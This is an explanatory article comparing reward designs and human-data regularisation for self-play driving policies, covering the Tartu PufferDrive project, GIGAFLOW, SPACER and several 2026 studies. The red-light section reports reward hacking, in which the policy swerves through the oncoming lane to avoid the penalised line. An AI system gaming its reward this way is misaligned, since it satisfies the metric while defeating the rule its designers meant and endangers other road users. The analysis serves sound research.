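Agents trained by self-play with a minimal reward learn to reach their goals without hitting each other, but they don't learn to stop at an empty junction, brake gently or give way to drivers with right of way. Designers can add reward terms for these habits or train the policy to stay closer to recorded human driving. The University of Tartu's attempt to follow GIGAFLOW's approach shows in detail which habits the agents don't learn.

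### GIGAFLOW's approach on one GPU

Sisask and colleagues want to drive a real car in Tartu, Estonia, so they trained in PufferDrive on a detailed map of the city with 436 km of lanes. Each episode places 32 vehicles in a 200-metre square, along with parked vehicles and pedestrians who follow fixed paths.

The reward has eight terms. An agent gets 0.25 points for each waypoint. It loses points for hitting a vehicle, hitting the road edge, crossing the line at a red light and accelerating harshly. Three small terms cover lane position, alignment with the lane and moving faster than 2.5 m/s. As in GIGAFLOW, training uses reward conditioning.

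Sisask and colleagues trained two networks of about 600,000 parameters, each for 8 to 10 days on one GPU. The first, Deep Sets, condenses each list of nearby objects into a summary before it picks an action. The second, a Transformer, can compare the objects with one another. Both fell far short of GIGAFLOW's driving scores in CARLA.

| CARLA routes | Deep Sets | Transformer | GIGAFLOW |
|---|---|---|---|
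| Leaderboard 1.0 test routes | 30 | 29 | 93 |
| LAV | 27 | 17 | 99 |
| longest6 | 18 | 23 | 92 |

On the LAV routes, the Transformer drove much further than Deep Sets (80% of the route against 52%) but scored lower. A car that gets further passes more lights and signs, and the Transformer handled these badly. Its infraction rates were 3.66 for red lights and 2.13 for stop signs, but 0.04 each for hitting vehicles and leaving the road. So nearly all of its penalty on these routes came from traffic lights and signs. In Waymax, where neither affects the score, the Transformer scored 96.4 and GIGAFLOW 99.2.

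The reward is only one of many differences between the projects, so it can't take all the blame for the gap:

- GIGAFLOW trained on versions of the CARLA maps, while the Tartu policies had never seen them. Some got stuck in turns tighter than any they had practised.
- The Transformer learned from 57 years of simulated driving and Deep Sets from 630. A trillion GIGAFLOW steps of 0.3 seconds come to about 9,500 years.
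- Both Tartu networks are several times smaller than GIGAFLOW's.
- CARLA's vehicles respond to steering and acceleration differently from PufferDrive's. The policies made no meaningful progress in CARLA until training randomly varied the strength of both.
- The Tartu agents see only the positions of their next two waypoints, whereas GIGAFLOW's agents see driving distances along the nearby lanes. This may be one reason why the Tartu policies left the planned route in 45% of CARLA drives, mostly by taking a wrong turn at an intersection.

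### Stop signs and red lights

The stop-sign failures have the clearest link to the reward, which has no term for stop signs. Tartu's map doesn't distinguish stop signs from yield signs, and yield signs are much more common there, so Sisask and colleagues decided not to penalise crossing a stop or yield line.

In 62% of 117 stop-sign violations reviewed from recordings, the car had no other vehicle to deal with and drove on. In 24%, it stopped to give way, but before or after the sign instead of at it. In the remaining 14%, it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation. The policy had mostly learned the purpose of a stop sign, which is to prevent collisions, without learning the rule.

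The Tartu reward did penalize running red lights, but it defined a violation differently from CARLA. Sisask and colleagues inspected 110 violations by the Transformer. In about 84% of them, the car had crossed the line before the light turned red but was not yet fully inside the intersection, which CARLA counts as a violation and the Tartu reward does not.

The other 16% were reward hacking. The penalised line spans only the lanes that enter the intersection, so the car avoided the penalty by swerving into the oncoming lane and driving around the line. This can earn a higher reward than crossing the line. With every weight at its maximum, as in the tests, the car loses 1 point for crossing the line. It loses about 0.025 points per step, or 0.25 per second, for facing the wrong way in a lane, so a two-second detour through the oncoming lane loses it about 0.5 points.

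Sisask and colleagues suggest an additional penalty for driving through the intersection while the light is red. They also note that GIGAFLOW ran very few red lights, although its reward appears to be very similar. A policy therefore won't necessarily exploit a loophole in its reward, and nobody has explained why only one of the two projects had this problem.

### Yielding emerges, but right of way does not

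To see which traffic rules the Transformer policy had learned, Sisask and colleagues staged scenes on the Tartu map. In 63 of them, a car on a main road and a car on a side road with a stop line would collide if neither slowed down. There were no collisions, so the policy had learned to yield. But in 59% of cases the car on the main road gave way, although it had priority. When Sisask and colleagues hid the stop lines from the policy, its yielding changed in only one scene.

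A small game shows why avoiding collisions doesn't teach right of way. Suppose a car gets 1 point for going first and 0.9 for waiting while the other car goes. If both wait, each gets 0.8, and if they collide, each loses 1 point. In each cell, the main-road car's reward comes first.

| | Side-road car goes | Side-road car waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Main-road car goes** | −1, −1 | 1, 0.9 |
| **Main-road car waits** | 0.9, 1 | 0.8, 0.8 |

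If one car goes and the other waits, neither can gain by changing its behaviour alone. This is true whichever car waits, and the total reward is the same either way. Agents that train only with copies of themselves can settle on either arrangement, and both will look safe in self-play. If human drivers have settled on the other arrangement, the policy will cause crashes when both cars go and deadlocks when both wait.

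Which side of the road to drive on is the same kind of choice. Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, point out that self-play agents have no prior reason to prefer either side. They add that agents surrounded by copies of themselves may drive closer together than human comfort and reaction times allow.

Some human habits are unstable under a minimal reward. Stopping fully at an empty junction takes time and prevents no collision, so agents have no reason to do it unless a penalty or human data supplies one. They also have no reason to drive comfortably. On nuPlan's Val14, the three-term self-play policy of Distelzweig and colleagues made as much progress as the rule-based planner PDM-Closed, but it scored 39 out of 100 for comfort and 67 overall, while PDM-Closed scored 95 and 92. Keeping to lanes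 is also partly a habit, and CaRL's policy did so only once its reward included a lane-centre factor.

In 128 scenes where the car started in the wrong lane for its turn, the Tartu policy failed to change lanes in time only once. It may have learned this from avoiding collisions, but the lane terms in its reward could also explain it, as could its training waypoints, which came from a graph of legal lane connections.

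The policy was less consistent with pedestrians. It stopped in 39% of 64 scenes where a pedestrian stood waiting at a crosswalk. When the pedestrian was already walking across, it stopped in 14% of scenes, passed behind the pedestrian in 71% and cut across in front in 15%. Passing behind someone avoids a collision, but many pedestrians would not consider it giving way.

Self-play policies can also yield too much. *CounterPlay* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that most failures of a well-trained self-play policy are timeouts, in which it keeps giving way or stays deadlocked. Its remedy, which needs no new reward terms or human data, rewinds a failed drive to an earlier moment and replays it with the same reward-conditioned policy set to other driving styles, from cautious to aggressive. If a retry reaches the goal without causing new accidents for other vehicles or making their accidents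 happen sooner, and succeeds again in a second run, the policy learns to imitate that retry when set to its normal style.

This extra training took a billion steps, 1% of the original run, and resolved a substantial fraction of the timeouts. But it can't teach a policy to stop at an empty junction, because it selects retries that arrive safely and, when retries are otherwise equal, prefers those that arrive earlier.

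### When the reward contains only penalties

As Jaeger and colleagues pointed out, a reward with only penalties can make parking the best policy. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, used one with two terms:

$$R = \min(d_{\text{vehicle}} - 1,\ 0) + \text{clip}(d_{\text{edge}} - 1,\ -2,\ 0)$$

Here $d_{\text{vehicle}}$ is the distance in metres to the nearest vehicle, and $d_{\text{edge}}$ is the distance to the road edge, which is negative if the car is off the road. Neither term can be positive, so a car parked more than a metre from everything gets the highest possible reward, 0.

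A car that stands still and a car that drives perfectly both get 0. But the reward favours standing still over driving with any risk of a mistake, and a policy in training always runs that risk.

Imitation supplies the missing reason to move. Lu and colleagues combined the reward with recordings of human driving:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t R_t\right] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{(s,a) \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\log \pi(a \mid s)\right]$$

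The second part is larger when the policy $\pi$ gives a higher probability to the action $a$ that a human driver took in situation $s$. The recordings $\mathcal{D}$ come from over 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, and $\lambda$ sets the weight on imitation.

The table compares policies trained on the hardest tenth of the recordings. A policy fails if it collides or leaves the road, and its distance is given relative to the human driver's.

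| Training | Failures in the hardest 1% of scenes | Distance driven, all scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.8% | 98% |
| Reward only | 4.3% | 71% |
| Both | 2.6% | 88% |

With the reward alone, the car still covered 71% of the distance instead of parking. One reason may be that the other vehicles replayed their recordings and could hit a car that stopped in their way. In one example, the car slowed down in an intersection and another vehicle hit it from behind.

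Imitation recovered more than half of the missing distance. Even with abundant human data, adding a small reward for progress increased the distance considerably with little harm to safety, while a large reward made the driving worse.

### A small reward and a pull towards human driving

In Lu and colleagues' project, human recordings did much of the teaching. Later self-play studies use far fewer of them and let the reward do most of the work. They first train a reference policy $\tau$ to copy human drivers, then freeze it and penalise the self-play policy $\pi$ for acting differently. The usual measure of this difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

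$$D_{\text{KL}}(\tau \,\|\, \pi) = \sum_a \tau(a \mid o) \log \frac{\tau(a \mid o)}{\pi(a \mid o)}$$

The sum runs over all actions $a$ available when the agent observes $o$. Suppose the reference policy brakes 90% of the time when approaching a junction. If the self-play policy also brakes 90% of the time, the divergence is 0. It is 0.37 if the self-play policy brakes half the time and 1.76 if it brakes only 10% of the time. The penalty therefore grows steeply as the policy becomes less likely to do something humans usually do.

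Cornelisse and Vinitsky applied this idea to self-play in Nocturne, calling it human-regularised PPO. Their reward was 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, and a car that collided or left the road dropped out of the scene. They deliberately left out distance to the goal, safe following distance and traffic rules, hoping that imitation would supply them. The reference policy learned from 200 scenes, or 30 minutes of driving. Training minimised

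$$(1 - \lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{PPO}} + \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}(\tau \,\|\, \pi)$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{PPO}}$ is the usual PPO loss and $\lambda$ was 0.06 in the main results.

When all cars used the same policy, the pull made little difference. In the training scenes, about 93% of cars reached their goals with or without it. But when one car drove among replayed human drivers in unseen scenes, its collision rate was 27% without the pull and 15% with it. Both rates are high, but training used only 200 scenes and stopped while the policies were still improving.

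*SPACER* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) used a much stronger reference, a large traffic model trained on the Waymo recordings. During training, this model takes the whole scene as input and gives a probability for each agent's possible actions. The self-play policy has only about 65,000 parameters and takes only the agent's own surroundings as input. Its task reward is a goal bonus with penalties of 0.75 for colliding and for leaving the road.

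SPACER also reverses the order of the two policies in the KL formula, which changes what the penalty discourages. If humans brake 90% of the time at a junction and the policy always brakes, the penalty is only 0.11. In the original order it would be infinite, because the policy never does something that humans sometimes do. SPACER's order therefore lets an agent settle on one human behavior, without having to keep some probability on all the others as the original order requires.

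Chang and colleagues measured realism with Waymo's score, which runs from 0 to 1 and compares simulated speeds, road positions and distances between vehicles with recorded ones. After a billion steps, plain self-play scored 0.71, human-regularised PPO 0.72 and SPACER 0.74. The best imitation model in the comparison scored 0.77 but ran about ten times slower.

Chang and colleagues also separately tested two ways of using the same human data. Adding the reference model's log-probability for each action to the reward didn't improve realism, which went from 0.70 to 0.69. Using the KL penalty instead raised it to 0.73. They think the reward version fails because human driving is so varied, and a policy that always takes the most likely action loses that variety.

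With the KL penalty in place, they could remove the goal bonus, and realism rose slightly, to 0.74. The remaining reward only penalized collisions and leaving the road, like Lu and colleagues' reward, and imitation again gave the agents an incentive to move.

### Thirty minutes of human driving

*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of this approach. The reward is 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. Training adds the KL penalty to the PPO loss with a weight of 0.075, keeping the penalty's original order. Each policy trained in PufferDrive for 20 billion steps, which took 15 hours on one GPU.

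The table shows how one car driven by this policy did among replayed human drivers in 10,000 unseen scenes. A drive succeeds if the car reaches its goal without colliding or leaving the road.

| Human driving used | At-fault collisions | All collisions | Left the road | Successful drives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| 10 minutes | 1.4% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
| 30 minutes | 0.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
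| 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |
| 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.1% | 97.6% |

Thirty minutes of human driving cut at-fault collisions by two thirds, but the car left the road more than twice as often, so the share of successful drives hardly changed. With only ten minutes, that share fell. The evidence is therefore much stronger that the policy coordinates better with humans than that it drives better overall.

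The remaining collisions were also milder when training included human data. Only 2% of at-fault collisions changed the car's speed by more than 15 mph, compared with 23% without human data. One reason is that a discounted goal reward makes agents rush. They finished in an average of 38 steps without human data and 64 with it. A composite reward would need a speed target or a comfort term for a similar effect.

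The 30 minutes include only the driving that the reference policy copied. The best policies also trained on maps, starting positions and goals from 50,000 recorded scenes. This variety mattered at least as much as the demonstrations. When self-play used only 10 scenes, with the same 30 minutes of human driving, the at-fault collision rate was 14% instead of 0.7%.

A lane map and a reward can teach a policy some local conventions, even when training also pulls it towards human driving habits from another city. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (Wang, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) adapted a policy trained on human driving in Boston to Singapore, where traffic keeps left rather than right. Training used a three-term reward, a KL penalty for diverging from the Boston policy, and starting points and goals generated from Singapore's lane map, but no recordings of Singapore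 drivers. The share of cars that reached their goals rose from 42% to over 90%, and realism rose from 0.68 to about 0.77.

### Is imitation another weighted term?

The method that Cornelisse and colleagues present as an alternative to reward engineering still minimises a weighted sum, so someone has to choose $\lambda$. A bad choice has the same kind of consequences as a bad reward weight. Lu and colleagues found that failures depended on the balance between imitation and reward. Cornelisse and Vinitsky saw more cars leave the road as they increased the pull toward the reference policy, because that policy had learned some bad actions. Even replaying the human actions they had inferred from recordings took cars off the road more than 12% of the time.

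The reference policy, like the rule-based driver behind Roach's reward, specifies how the car should drive, but it seems to limit the trained policy less. In the 2026 study, the reference policy built from 30 minutes of data succeeded in only 37% of drives among replayed humans, while the self-play policy trained to stay close to it succeeded in 97%. SPACER's realism also barely changed when Chang and colleagues replaced its reference model with a much weaker one.

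The pull in the 2026 study also differs from an ordinary shaping term because it acts on the choice of action in each situation and is not part of the return. A car can't collect points from it by waiting in a convenient place, as it could with a bonus for lane position. Standing still reduces the penalty only where the reference policy would also stand still.

It also doesn't seem to prevent training with large mini-batches. The 2026 study used mini-batches of 32,768 samples, although it also made many updates, about 610,000.

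The strongest argument for human data is that some driving habits are hard to write as rules. Sisask and colleagues could not find a general rule for deciding whether a car had yielded at a stop line, and they suggest learning such behaviour from people. Extra reward terms may also add little realism. In tests by Distelzweig and colleagues, a policy trained with a three-term reward had a realism score of 0.64, policies trained with a longer, GIGAFLOW-style reward scored 0.65 to 0.68, and a model that imitated human drivers scored 0.74.

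Realism scores are also biased, because they measure similarity to one recorded drive. Chang and colleagues show a case in which the human driver turned into a parking lot and their agent safely continued straight on. The agent got a low score for its position on the map, although it never left the road.

Cornelisse and Vinitsky doubted whether a KL penalty can make up for missing reward terms, and the later studies only partly answer that question. The penalty makes agents slow down, keep their distance and coordinate better with replayed drivers. None of the three self-play studies reports how often its agents run red lights or stop signs. In the 2026 study, the agents can't learn to obey traffic lights from human drivers because the agents' inputs don't include the lights.
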